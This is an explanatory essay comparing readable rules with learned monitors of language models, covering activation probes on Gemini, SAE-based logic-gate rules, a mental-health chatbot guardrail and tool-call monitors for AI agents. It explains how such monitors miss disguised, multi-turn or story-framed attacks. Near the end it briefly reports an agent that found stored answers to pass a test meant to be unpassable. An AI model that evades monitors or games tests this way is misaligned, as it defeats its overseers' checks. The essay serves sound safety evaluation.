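A readable rule can rest on bad outcome data. The pneumonia records listed deaths under treatment, but the hospitals needed to know who would die without it, and withholding treatment to find out would be unethical. An opaque model trained on the same records has the same fault, but in a readable rule people can at least notice it from an implausible minus sign. Bad data can also produce points that look reasonable. If police patrol one district more heavily, they will rearrest more of its residents for the same conduct, and a card for predicting rearrest may then give points for earlier arrests. To find this fault, an auditor has to examine how the police recorded the outcomes as well as the card.

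The rule may also leave out something that matters, as the apartment model left out the number of bathrooms per bedroom. Anyone who looks for such a gap on a card can find it, because the card lists everything the model uses, and an analyst can add the missing factor if data on it exist. It is much harder to tell whether a neural network has learned to use the ratio. The price experiments suggest, though, that people should look for gaps before they start using the card.

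People who know a rule can game it. The late-payment card described earlier gives a borrower 1 point for each tenth of her credit limit in use. The borrower with 16 points could lower her total to 12, and her predicted risk from 26.8% to 14.0%, by reducing her balance from 60% to 20% of the limit just before applying for a loan. Paying with her savings may really make her a safer borrower, but moving the debt to a lender that does not report it would improve only her score. Staff can game a card too. A doctor who wants a bed for the 74-year-old woman can add 3 points to her score by recording 30 breaths a minute instead of 28.

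Designers can reduce gaming by relying on facts that are hard to fake, such as the borrower's earlier late payment, which adds 9 points and cannot be undone. Auditors can look for suspiciously many patients recorded at exactly 30 breaths a minute, or for borrowers who default more often than their scores predict. Secrecy gives only partial protection, because people who apply repeatedly can learn what improves their score, and it stops honest applicants from finding errors. The case for secrecy is stronger in fraud detection, where a thief could use a published scorecard to plan a payment just below the threshold. A bank could show the scorecard to a regulator or a court but not to the public. Those outsiders could then check the bank's decisions, but a customer whose payment it blocked could not.

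## Turning learned monitors of language models into readable rules

Companies that offer language models to the public have to pick out a few harmful requests from many ordinary ones, much as banks have to pick out fraud. A bank's fraud scorecard is a rule that a regulator can read, even if the bank shows it to no one else. The learned models that language model companies use take little compute but often have no readable rule. Researchers have started to turn these learned models into short rules, partly using the same steps that produce a clinical scorecard.

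### Why companies monitor, and what a probe does

A monitor is a system that watches an AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activity and flags some of them. Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this training is not yet robust enough to rely on. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) list other things companies watch for in *Speculative Probing*, including leaked personal data, made-up facts, misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, and hidden instructions in the material an AI agent reads.

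A company can have a second language model read every request, but this may double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe is much cheaper because it is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes anyway.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers represents every token as a list of numbers. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, either for the last token or averaged over the whole text, and computes

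s = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₃₅₈₄z₃₅₈₄,

where the z's are the activations and the w's are fixed weights. It raises a flag if s is above a threshold. To find the weights, the developer runs labelled examples through the language model, records the activations and fits a logistic regression.

Averaging token scores over a text can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose 20 tokens in a text of 2,000 score 5 each and the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless text. Zhang and colleagues inserted personal data into half of about 1,100 long documents and trained probes to detect it. A small neural network that read activations averaged over each document classified 72 of the 100 test documents correctly, while two probes that could respond to individual positions classified all 100 correctly.

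### What cheap probes achieve

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of them on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short, and tested them on several kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. The table compares a plain linear probe, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request.

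| | Linear probe, averaged | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
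| Missed attacks, disguised by known tricks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines these and other tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Running the selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model classifier. In the main table, the selected probe beats only Flash Lite, the smallest of the three Gemini models tested, although Kramár and colleagues write in one caption that their probes perform better than language models.

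A combined monitor relies on the probe alone when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the combined monitor had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide, and the researchers used the test results to find the best share of prompts to send. They report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

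The selected probe is more complex than a simple sum. It puts each token's activations through a small neural network, takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and uses the highest of these averages. The linear probe's much larger error suggests that simplicity reduces accuracy here. It missed far more of the attacks that were hidden in very long prompts, built up over several turns or disguised by known tricks. Combining the tokens differently did not help overall. A linear probe that used the highest value of a moving average missed only 1.7% of attacks in very long prompts, but it raised false alarms on 13.6% of ordinary prompts of that length, and its weighted error was 8.63%. However, the researchers' linear probes may have been badly trained. On a set of public tasks, their linear probe did far worse than an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work, which they blame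 on training settings chosen for larger probes. The logistic regression's median AUROC was only about 0.03 below that of their best probes.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They used conversations written by GPT-4o for training and six outside datasets of mostly real text for testing. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about the same as that of medium-sized language-model monitors, and they used roughly a millionth of the compute.

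The probes would perform worse as the only safeguard than their AUROC suggests. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations by mistake, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. In 10,000 conversations, 100 of them high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, with a language model or a person checking the conversations they flag.

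GPT-4o also labeled the test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's labels even where they were wrong. The researchers checked some of these labels by hand and found substantial agreement.

They also found faults by testing the probe on sentences of their own. It flagged a question about fetching a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". It could also fail to flag prompts in favour of "responsible money laundering".

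### A weighted sum that nobody can read

This fault would have been obvious in a scorecard that gave 3 points for the word "emergency". A linear probe has the same form as a scorecard's regression, and anyone with the weights and activations can recompute its decisions, but its thousands of inputs have no names. If activation 1,742 contributed most to a flag, the user whose request was blocked could not argue that its value was wrong, even if the weights were published.

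More elaborate probes have the same problem. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds terms that multiply activations together, so the probe can respond to combinations as well as to single activations. This improved accuracy over linear probes by up to 10% for certain categories of harmful prompt on some models. The paper calls the result interpretable because it attributes each decision to particular combinations of activations, but the activations have no readable labels, so their combinations don't either.

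Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to supply the names. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. It learns to rebuild the original activations from the active features. The SAEs used below turn Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 activations at each layer into 16,384 features. Each feature is a weighted sum of all the activations and is active when that sum passes a threshold.

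Researchers hope that each feature will fire on one recognisable thing. A language model writes a short description of a feature based on texts on which the feature fires, and the website Neuronpedia publishes these descriptions. One feature of Gemma-2-9B, for instance, is labelled "promotional offers related to insurance or service policies".

An SAE probe uses SAE features as its inputs instead of raw activations. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives a common method, which keeps the features whose average values differ most between the two classes and fits a linear probe to them. The SAE supplies the features, as the radiologist supplies the words on the breast-lesion card.

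### From a logistic regression to a few logic gates

An SAE probe may still add up hundreds of features. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) reduces such a probe to a rule with about four features and at most five logic gates. A gate combines two yes-or-no values into one. An AND gate, for example, outputs yes only if both inputs are yes.

Their program first makes every feature binary. For each feature at each layer it records whether the feature fired on the last token, whether it fired anywhere in the text, and whether it fired at least twice. With 42 layers this gives about two million yes-or-no inputs. The program then ranks them by

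|P(input is yes, given a positive example) − P(input is yes, given a negative example)|.

An input that is yes for 70% of spam messages and 10% of other messages scores 0.60. The program keeps the K inputs with the highest scores and tries several values of K.

Spanioli and David build rules from these inputs in three ways. One, which they call Compile, starts with an L1-penalized logistic regression, multiplies its coefficients and constant by the same number S, and rounds the results to whole numbers. Clinical scores turn regression coefficients into points the same way, with 1/B in place of S.

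Suppose that a spam monitor has four inputs, and that S is 2. (The numbers are invented.)

| Feature that fires in the message | Coefficient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional offer | 2.0 | 4 |
| Loan offer | 1.2 | 2 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.7 | 1 |
| Personal greeting | −1.6 | −3 |
| Constant | −1.0 | −2 |

The monitor flags a message if its features add up to at least 2 points, which makes the sum 0 or more once the constant is included. A doctor could use this as a scoring card. Rounding changes none of the 16 possible decisions in this example.

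Compile next hands the sum to software that engineers use to design computer chips. The software looks for a small network of gates that gives the same answer as the sum for every combination of inputs. For the spam card, one such network flags a message in either of two cases:

- it contains a promotional or a loan offer, and no personal greeting;
- it contains a promotional offer together with a loan offer or exclamation marks.

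That takes five gates if reversing a yes to a no doesn't count as a gate, as in GateWatch. This step loses no accuracy, because the gates always give the same answer as the points.

Real networks are much larger, so the program has to prune them. For each gate, it tries replacing the output with a constant yes, a constant no, or one of the gate's inputs, and measures how much accuracy falls on a validation set of 100 examples. It makes the least harmful replacements, uses the chip software to simplify what is left, and repeats until the rule is small enough. In the spam example, it might replace the whole second case with a constant no. Only three of the 16 decisions would change, and the rule would shrink to two gates that flag any offer without a personal greeting.

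The short rule is easy to read, so spammers can see as easily as auditors that an advertisement gets past it by opening with a personal greeting. The points card would still have caught a greeting followed by a promotional offer and a loan offer, so pruning made the rule easier to evade. A validation set without such messages would not reveal this.

The other two methods, Search and Train, produce logical rules without starting from a regression. Search tries many logical formulas and keeps those that fit the data well for their length. Train tunes a network of gates in small steps, much like training a neural network, and then fixes each gate as the logical operation with the highest weight.

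A five-gate rule has at most six inputs, so it has at most 64 input combinations. When the monitor is in use, the computer looks up the answer in a table of these combinations instead of working through the gates. The table is the same kind of complete list that an auditor would draw up for a small scorecard.

### How much accuracy the short rules lose

Spanioli and David tested GateWatch on 24 yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam, sentiment, paraphrases and wrong answers to questions. They took the tasks and the competing probes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which found that SAE probes did not consistently beat probes on raw activations across 113 datasets. Accuracy here means the share of correct classifications.

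| Probe | What it reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best activation probe for each task | layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Logistic regression on activations | layer 20, last token | 83.76% |
| SAE probe, 16,384 features | layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch, Search, 3.8 features on average | all layers and tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch, Compile, 4.0 features on average | all layers and tokens | 78.48% |
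| GateWatch, Search | layer 20, last token | 74.02% |
| GateWatch, Compile | layer 20, last token | 70.95% |

With at most five gates, Search scored 1.17 percentage points below the SAE probe (95% confidence interval: 3.6 points worse to 1.3 points better) and beat it on 10 of the 24 tasks. Search scored 3.35 points below the best activation probe. Comparing the rule's 3.8 features with the SAE probe's 16,384 exaggerates how much shorter the rule is, because the probe's penalty set most of its weights to zero and left 265 features on average.

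One of the ten wins, on recognising AI-written text, means little because 98.8% of the test examples belong to one class. Search scored 98.84%, about what a rule would get by always giving the same answer.

A fairer test of the short rules gives all the probes the same information. When GateWatch could read only layer 20 and the last token, like the other probes, Search fell 7.64 points behind the SAE probe. Access to the other layers and tokens recovered most of that loss. The SAE and activation probes did not get this extra access in the accuracy tests, so a logistic regression that read every layer might lead by more than the table shows.

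At layer 20, most of Compile's accuracy loss came from pruning. Before pruning, the rounded regression used up to 256 binary features, needed 6,157 gates on average, and scored 79.17%. That is 2.49 points below the SAE probe, which used a similar number of features but did not binarise them or round its weights. Pruning the rule to five gates lowered accuracy by another 8.2 points. As with the clinical cards, rounding the weights accounted for little of the loss.

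Spanioli and David also tested whether logic gates were too simple. They gave the features chosen by each Search rule to a logistic regression, a decision tree, XGBoost and a small neural network, which scored between 80.39% and 80.61%. Once the features were fixed, then, using gates lost almost no accuracy. This makes sense because four yes-or-no features allow only 16 different inputs, which leaves little for a more complicated model to learn.

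The average combines very different results for different kinds of task. On 13 tasks that depend on what a text contains, Search was 2.57 points more accurate than the SAE probe. It recognised five-star Amazon reviews with 95.5% accuracy, compared with the probe's 89.4%, and sad tweets with 68.1%, compared with 58.1%. On 11 tasks that depend on how sentences or ideas relate to each other, Search was 5.58 points less accurate. When judging whether an excuse for neglecting a duty is reasonable, it was 72.2% accurate and the probe 80.7%.

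A rule that records only which features fired has trouble with relations, as does a scorecard that gives points for single words. Many things a company wants to monitor are relations. For example, whether an AI agent's action is harmful often depends on what the user asked it to do.

GateWatch's gates can express exclusive-or, which no sum of points can, but the ranking step may drop the features needed for it. In the fraud example described earlier, suppose that the four combinations of card and purchase are equally common. Half the fraudulent payments then involve a foreign card, and so do half the honest ones. The same is true of foreign purchases, so both features score zero in the ranking and the program drops them before it builds any rule. Spanioli and David acknowledge that ranking features one at a time can miss useful combinations.

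### Opposite cases that look the same

Using very few features also limits how accurate any rule can be. Spanioli and David describe two prompts with opposite labels. If each feature is written as 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not, the top eight features give 01010011 for one prompt and 01010000 for the other. The top four give 0101 for both, so any rule that uses only those four must give both prompts the same label and get one of them wrong.

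If a pattern of features occurs in 30 tweets that are sad and 10 that aren't, the best rule labels all 40 sad and makes 10 mistakes. Adding up the larger count for every pattern and dividing by the number of examples gives the highest accuracy any model could reach with those features. A scorecard has the same limit because it gives the same score to patients who tick the same boxes, even when their outcomes differ.

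The researchers counted such collisions for the task of recognising sad tweets.

| Features kept | Examples that share a pattern with an opposite case | Test examples whose pattern occurred in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95.1% | not reported |
| 16 | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| 32 | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 8.1% |
| 128 | 0.2% | 6.8% |

More features remove the collisions, but with 128 features, nearly every new tweet has a pattern that did not appear in the training data. The program therefore can't look up a stored answer and needs a rule that generalises from similar patterns. A sum of weights does this well, but a short list of gates captures fewer of the differences between patterns.

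### What the labels are worth

A GateWatch rule is only as readable as its feature labels, which Spanioli and David warn are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong. One of their rules, for detecting whether a sentence answers a question, uses five features with labels about scientific processes, intellectual property, social activism, crises and emergencies, and punctuation. A reader can follow the logic that connects them but couldn't explain why it should work or notice if it were wrong.

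Researchers can test a feature's label by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will fire. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports such tests for the 100 most important features at a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. When one language model wrote the labels and another made the predictions, the average AUROC was 0.551, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Swapping the two models' roles raised it to 0.669. Training the SAE differently raised the two averages to 0.732 and 0.743, so better labels are possible, but even these would mislead a reader fairly often. Labels for Gemma's features may be better or worse.

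A label can also be wrong because it is based on too few examples. *From Input to Output* (2026) examines a feature that fires on the English word "the" in most of its 45 example texts on Neuronpedia. The researchers fed in words one at a time and found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. The feature seemed to respond to Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", which combine a preposition with an article. An auditor who trusted the examples would not suspect that a monitor using this feature might treat Italian speakers differently.

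Even if every label were right, an outsider would have trouble disputing a flag, because checking whether a feature fired requires the language model's activations. Anyone can compute these for an open model such as Gemma, but not for one that a company keeps private. The check also isn't perfectly repeatable. When Spanioli and David ran their rules in fast serving software, 14 of 7,014 predictions differed from a reference program's, probably because of tiny rounding differences near a feature's threshold.

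They have not tested whether people who run monitors can use these rules better than a list of a probe's largest weights, and the apartment-price experiments are a reason to doubt that people can.

The evidence for GateWatch's speed looks stronger than the evidence for its accuracy. On one graphics processor, Gemma-2-9B kept 97% to 98% of its normal throughput while 1,000 rules ran beside it, although many of those rules were made up for the speed test. The accuracy figures come from fixed benchmark datasets, with about 1,000 balanced training examples for most tasks and only 99 test examples for three of them, including toxic language. Spanioli and David did not test the rules on live traffic or on AI agents.

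Live traffic would be harder because harmful requests are rare. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless requests would raise about 50 false alarms per 1,000, while the selected Gemini probe raised about seven per 1,000 on ordinary coding requests. A probe's operator can raise its threshold until the false alarms are tolerable, or pass uncertain cases to a language model. A GateWatch rule outputs only yes or no, so its operator can do neither. An operator who wanted both a readable rule and an adjustable threshold could stop Compile halfway, when it has produced a whole-number sum, and use that sum as the score.

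## Fixed rules and model judges in deployed AI systems

Google reports that it runs probes on Gemini for its users. A company that builds a chatbot or agent on another firm's model usually cannot do this because it cannot see the model's activations. It has to monitor the model's inputs and outputs instead.

Fixed rules suit structured events, such as the tool calls made by an AI agent. An agent is a language model that acts through software tools, and each tool call is a record of the tool it uses and the inputs. A rule might block any call that deletes a system folder, and anyone with the rule and the record can reproduce the decision.

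An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether another system's behaviour breaks a rule. It can read free text and decide, for example, whether a chatbot's reply encourages self-harm, which no list of forbidden words could determine. But nobody can follow how it reaches its decision.

In a combined design, a model extracts facts from the text and fixed rules determine what to do about them. The breast-lesion card is used in a similar way, with a radiologist identifying the lesion's features and the card's fixed rules scoring them.

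### A guardrail for mental-health chatbots

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) built a combined guardrail that checks a chatbot's reply before it reaches the user. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both on the research team, decided on its four checks.

| Check | When a reply fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The message signals a crisis or the conversation is about self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911, the American crisis and emergency numbers | Fallback message replaces the reply |
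| Referral | The user's condition is moderate or worse, and the reply does not suggest a licensed professional | Guardrail adds a referral line |
| Medication | The reply names a medicine and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Fallback message replaces the reply |
| Non-reinforcement | The conversation is about self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply affirms the behaviour or gives a numeric target, such as a calorie limit | Fallback message replaces the reply |

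Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model, answers sixteen questions about the message and the reply, such as whether the message mentions lethal means. A text search for 988 and 911 then overrides one of its answers. If any of four crisis signals is present, the severity is "crisis". Otherwise, the severity is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for impairment in daily life.

Suppose a user writes that he has slept badly and argued with his family since losing his job, and the chatbot recommends a regular bedtime. If the model finds moderate distress, mild impairment and no crisis signal, the severity is moderate. The reply doesn't suggest seeing a professional, so the guardrail adds a referral line. If the chatbot had also told him to see a therapist, the reply would have passed unchanged.

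Because the rules use only these sixteen facts, the researchers could test every possible case in advance. The message has four yes-or-no crisis signals, two grades with four levels each, and one of four contexts. Two facts about crisis resources in the reply have three valid combinations, and the other seven facts about it are yes or no. That gives

2⁴ × 4² × 4 × 3 × 2⁷ = 393,216

combinations. A program confirmed that each of them leads to exactly one outcome and that a reply passes only when it fails no check. It is the same exercise as listing the 32 cases of the pneumonia card. The researchers also used a logic solver to prove seven properties of the rules. One is an exception that a clinician requested: disordered eating does not by itself trigger the crisis-resources check.

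### The guardrail against a judge

Lyu and colleagues compared the guardrail with an LLM judge on 294 conversations, each with one message and one reply. The judge was the same Llama model, prompted with the full text of the rules. The two reached the same outcome in 104 conversations (35.4%).

| | Guardrail | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged for lacking a crisis number that they contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
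| False crisis alarms, by the clinicians' labels | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Missed failures of the crisis check | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Replies blocked after messages sampled as harmless | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Outcomes that changed when the model's output was partly random | 37 of 294 | 30 of 294 |
| Seconds per conversation | 14.0 | 4.0 |

When the researchers used the same Llama model to extract facts, it correctly reported a crisis resource in 54 of the 55 replies that the judge had wrongly flagged. The model could therefore find the resource, but as the judge it misapplied the rule. The guardrail cannot make this mistake because it uses the text search. The judge did not receive the result of that search, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. This mistake explains little of the overall disagreement. When the researchers corrected it and combined the judge's answers on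 the four checks using the guardrail's procedure, agreement rose only to 41.5%.

The judge also flagged 106 replies for reinforcing harmful behaviour. The paper's first author examined 20 of them and found that 19 neither affirmed the behaviour nor gave a numeric target. Letting the judge write out its reasons reduced the flags from 106 to 35, so the original prompt, which did not allow reasoning, caused some of the errors.

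The judge raised far fewer false crisis alarms than the guardrail and blocked fewer replies to harmless messages. With only 13 failures, the study is too small to compare how many each would miss, so it is unclear which is safer. The labels are also uncertain, because the two clinicians disagreed on 14 of 94 messages about whether the crisis check was relevant, and the more experienced clinician's view usually settled such disagreements.

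### What remains opaque

The rules can be inspected, but a language model supplies 15 of the 16 facts. The proofs show that the rules are consistent but do not establish that the facts are true. Lyu and colleagues could not measure the error rate for most of the facts because the clinicians had labelled which checks were relevant to a message, rather than the individual facts.

A revision of the guardrail showed how much its decisions depend on the fact extractor. The clinicians added self-injury without suicidal intent as a trigger for the crisis check and narrowed the definition of acute distress. The researchers reworded the extraction questions to match, then tested the old and new versions on 500 borderline health prompts that most models in a safety panel had rated harmless. The new version blocked 80 replies (16.0%), up from 30 (6.0%).

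Because the guardrail stores its facts, the researchers could separate the causes of the 50 additional blocks. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one outcome, while applying the old rules to the new facts blocked 74 replies. Rewording the questions therefore accounted for 44 of the additional blocks, and changing the rules accounted for 6. In 56 conversations, the model left acute distress undetermined, and the guardrail blocked all of those replies.

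A model judge that gives only a verdict leaves no stored facts on which to rerun a rule. Stored facts also let a user dispute a decision in plain words, for example by arguing that his message showed no acute distress. Nobody has tested whether outside auditors find more errors when they have these records.

### Assuming the worst about unknown facts

When the model cannot determine a fact, the guardrail defaults to the worst case. It treats an unknown crisis signal as present, unknown distress as high, and an unknown context as self-harm. This is equivalent to scoring a blank item on a clinical card as abnormal.

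Lyu and colleagues calculated what other policies would have done with the same facts from the 500 borderline prompts.

| Policy for unknown facts | Unchanged | Referral line added | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | 56 | 364 | 80 |
| Assume nothing is wrong | 471 | 5 | 24 |

Assuming the worst about unknown facts caused the guardrail to change or block 415 replies that would otherwise have passed. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. Sending only those where the unknown facts could change the outcome would still have meant reviewing at least 415.

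The prompts were mostly harmless, so they are mainly useful for testing the policy's drawbacks. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence on whether the policy catches crises that the alternatives would miss. The clinicians saw the drawbacks and chose to keep the policy.

How much accuracy is lost also depends on the conversations. In the 294 conversations used for the comparison with the judge, assuming by default that nothing was wrong would have changed only two outcomes. Most of the guardrail's many false alarms there came from facts that the model did report, so a less cautious default would not have prevented them.

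An unclear instruction may explain much of the accuracy lost on the borderline prompts. The extraction questions do not specify whether a message with no sign of distress should be graded "none" or "undetermined". Unknown grades for distress or impairment caused 359 of the 364 added referrals, and a clearer question might prevent many of them.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitor for agents' tool calls that holds an action for human review if its LLM judge is unavailable or another component fails. This avoids guessing but is practical only if such failures are rare.

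A default score can also reward missing information. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that automatically rewrote the prompt of a model judge that rated software from 1 to 5. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped returning ratings. The system recorded each missing rating as a 3. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program accepted the rewrite as an improvement.

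### Rules and learned scores for tool calls

Checking tool calls requires less fact extraction than checking conversations because the software already records the tool, its inputs and its permissions. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that reads an agent's whole plan before any step runs. Nine rules check for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions and excessive cost. A separate search checks the inputs for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious web addresses. Each violation has a severity.

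NEXUS also has a learned risk score, a logistic regression with nine inputs such as the length of the plan and the number of steps of each type. NEXUS blocks any plan with two or more critical violations. If a plan has exactly one, NEXUS blocks it when the risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm. For less serious violations, it requests confirmation or revision. It also requests confirmation when a plan breaks no rule but has a risk score of 0.70 or more.

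The table gives F1 scores, which combine positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity as 2 × PPV × sensitivity/(PPV + sensitivity). A perfect score is 1.

| Test | Rules alone | Learned score alone | NEXUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 plans from the researchers' own templates, F1 | 0.949 | 0.549 | 0.949 |
| Same plans, share given the right response | 36.7% | 19.5% | 64.1% |
| R-Judge, 564 records of agents' actions, F1 | 0.849 | not reported | 0.861 |
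| AgentHarm, 352 tasks, F1 | 0.591 | not reported | 0.591 |

On the researchers' own plans, the learned score did not help NEXUS find more unsafe plans. It changed the response to 35 plans from confirmation to blocking, correctly in every case. But a fixed rule that blocked every plan with a critical violation would also have blocked those 35, though it might have blocked others by mistake. This gain is therefore weak evidence that the monitor needs a learned component. The small gain on R-Judge came from an added rule that mainly helped with smart-home devices, and F1 was 0.848 without that rule.

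The test set may not have been fully separate either. The benchmark has 428 plans, but the stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 491. The 300 training plans and 128 test plans already account for all 428, so the validation plans used to choose the thresholds probably came from the test set.

Hossain and colleagues also wrote 200 harder plans that avoided the rules' vocabulary. On these plans, GPT-4o as a judge had an F1 of 0.956, compared with 0.881 for NEXUS. GPT-4o chose the right response for 55.5% of the plans. The paper reports 43.5% for NEXUS, but its table of individual decisions implies 48.5%. NEXUS took about 0.2 milliseconds per plan and GPT-4o about 1.2 seconds.

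Many dangerous plans span several turns, such as reading a customer file in one turn and sending it to an outside address in another. NEXUS caught none of 95 such attacks when it judged each turn separately. When it kept a record of exposed data, permissions, costs and earlier unsafe attempts, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The record needed no further learning, but the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules that caught them.

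On AgentHarm, NEXUS did little better than chance. It flagged 70.5% of the harmful tasks and, judging by its reported precision, about 68% of the harmless ones. The benchmark often pairs a harmful task with a harmless one that uses the same tools, and NEXUS received the list of tools without the user's request.

### Can rules decide every threat?

Yang (2026), in a follow-up also titled *AgentTrust*, argues that fixed rules can recognise some dangerous actions by their pattern, such as a command that deletes every file on a computer, but cannot distinguish others from ordinary work. For example, an engineer may print a stored password to repair a program, and a compromised agent may issue the same command to steal the password, so a rule that blocks the theft also blocks the repair.

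Yang proves that no function of an action's text can distinguish between two actions with identical text. The proof is sound, but it applies equally to an LLM judge that reads only the command. The judge can do better only if it has more information, such as what the user asked for, and a fixed rule could use that information too if someone recorded it as a fact. The mental-health guardrail records the meaning of a conversation in this way. Yang's proof therefore shows that a monitor needs the right inputs, but not that the final decision has to be opaque.

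People can look for an agent's purpose in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

Yang's other examples differ in their text. For example, an agent can upload either a finished program or a file of passwords to the same approved server. Rules may work badly in such cases because there are too many variations to list. Yang tested this by writing extra rules for cloud services and trying them on 189 new actions. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for six of the eight categories, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

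| Category | Yang's classification | Original rules | With extra rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent changes made through the command line | fixed pattern | 73 | 77 | 82 |
| Network traffic to outside addresses | depends on intent | 52 | 65 | 83 |
| Automated building and deployment of software | depends on intent | 36 | 48 | 96 |
| Installing software packages | depends on intent | 50 | 50 | 80 |
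| Monitoring and other easily mistaken harmless work | depends on intent | 59 | 59 | 78 |
| Databases | depends on intent | 29 | 29 | 86 |
| All actions | | 48 | 56 | 85 |

Yang writes that the extra rules did not improve any category that depends on intent, but the table shows gains of 12 and 13 points in two of the five. The extra rules also reduced the share of dangerous actions missed from 52.9% to 33.3%, while false alarms stayed at 22.4%. If every rule that caught an attack also caught its harmless counterpart, false alarms should have risen. Each category has only about 24 actions, so the gains in those two categories amount to a few actions each. A different author might also have written better rules.

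The judge's lead is large enough to take seriously, and it does not depend on one model, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%. But Yang's results come from replaying a small, selected set of actions, and nobody has independently replicated them.

The rules did better on 630 actions of the kind they were written for, choosing the right verdict for 95.4%, compared with 91.0% for the best judge. Letting a confident judge make the rules' verdict stricter raised accuracy to 98.3%. It also cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%. Yang picked the best configuration after seeing the results and had patched the rules before this test, so new actions of the same kind might give worse results.

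On the 189 less familiar actions, the same combination reached only about 78%, compared with about 85% for the judge alone, because the judge could not overrule the rules' false alarms.

Yang also tried to save money by storing the judge's verdicts and reusing them for similar actions. On 98 actions that mostly depend on intent, this gave the right verdict about 58% of the time, little better than always giving the most common answer. For an attack, the most similar stored action was often a harmless one that looked nearly the same, and vice versa. Showing the judge the stored cases as examples worked better. It raised accuracy from 70% to 84% when the system kept only verdicts on which two judges agreed, but only to 72% when it kept every verdict.

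### Fixed checks that overrule a judge

Wahi uses fixed checks that an LLM judge cannot overrule in a system that automatically improves prompts for tasks such as reviewing contracts. One language model diagnoses failures and another proposes an edit to the prompt. Fixed checks then look for problems such as too many added examples or an instruction to read files, before the judge grades the edit. An edit must pass both the checks and the judge before the software applies it. The software then reruns the test cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.

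In about 50 rounds across ten sets of test cases, the checks intervened 13 times. Six interventions undid edits that the judge had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three stopped edits that told the model to read files or run commands, and one was triggered by the empty scoring guide. Another was triggered when an agent found stored answers and used them to pass a test case designed to be impossible to pass honestly.

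The other two stopped edits for having too many examples, but the system's own rules were at fault. The instructions to the models allowed three examples per edit, while the check allowed only one. An auditor could find such a contradiction by reading both rules.

For some of the contract work, an LLM judge decides whether an answer passes, so the judge's errors can affect a fixed rule that compares pass rates before and after an edit. Wahi describes his own systems and reports no comparison run without the checks, so the 13 interventions do not show how much the checks improved the final prompts.

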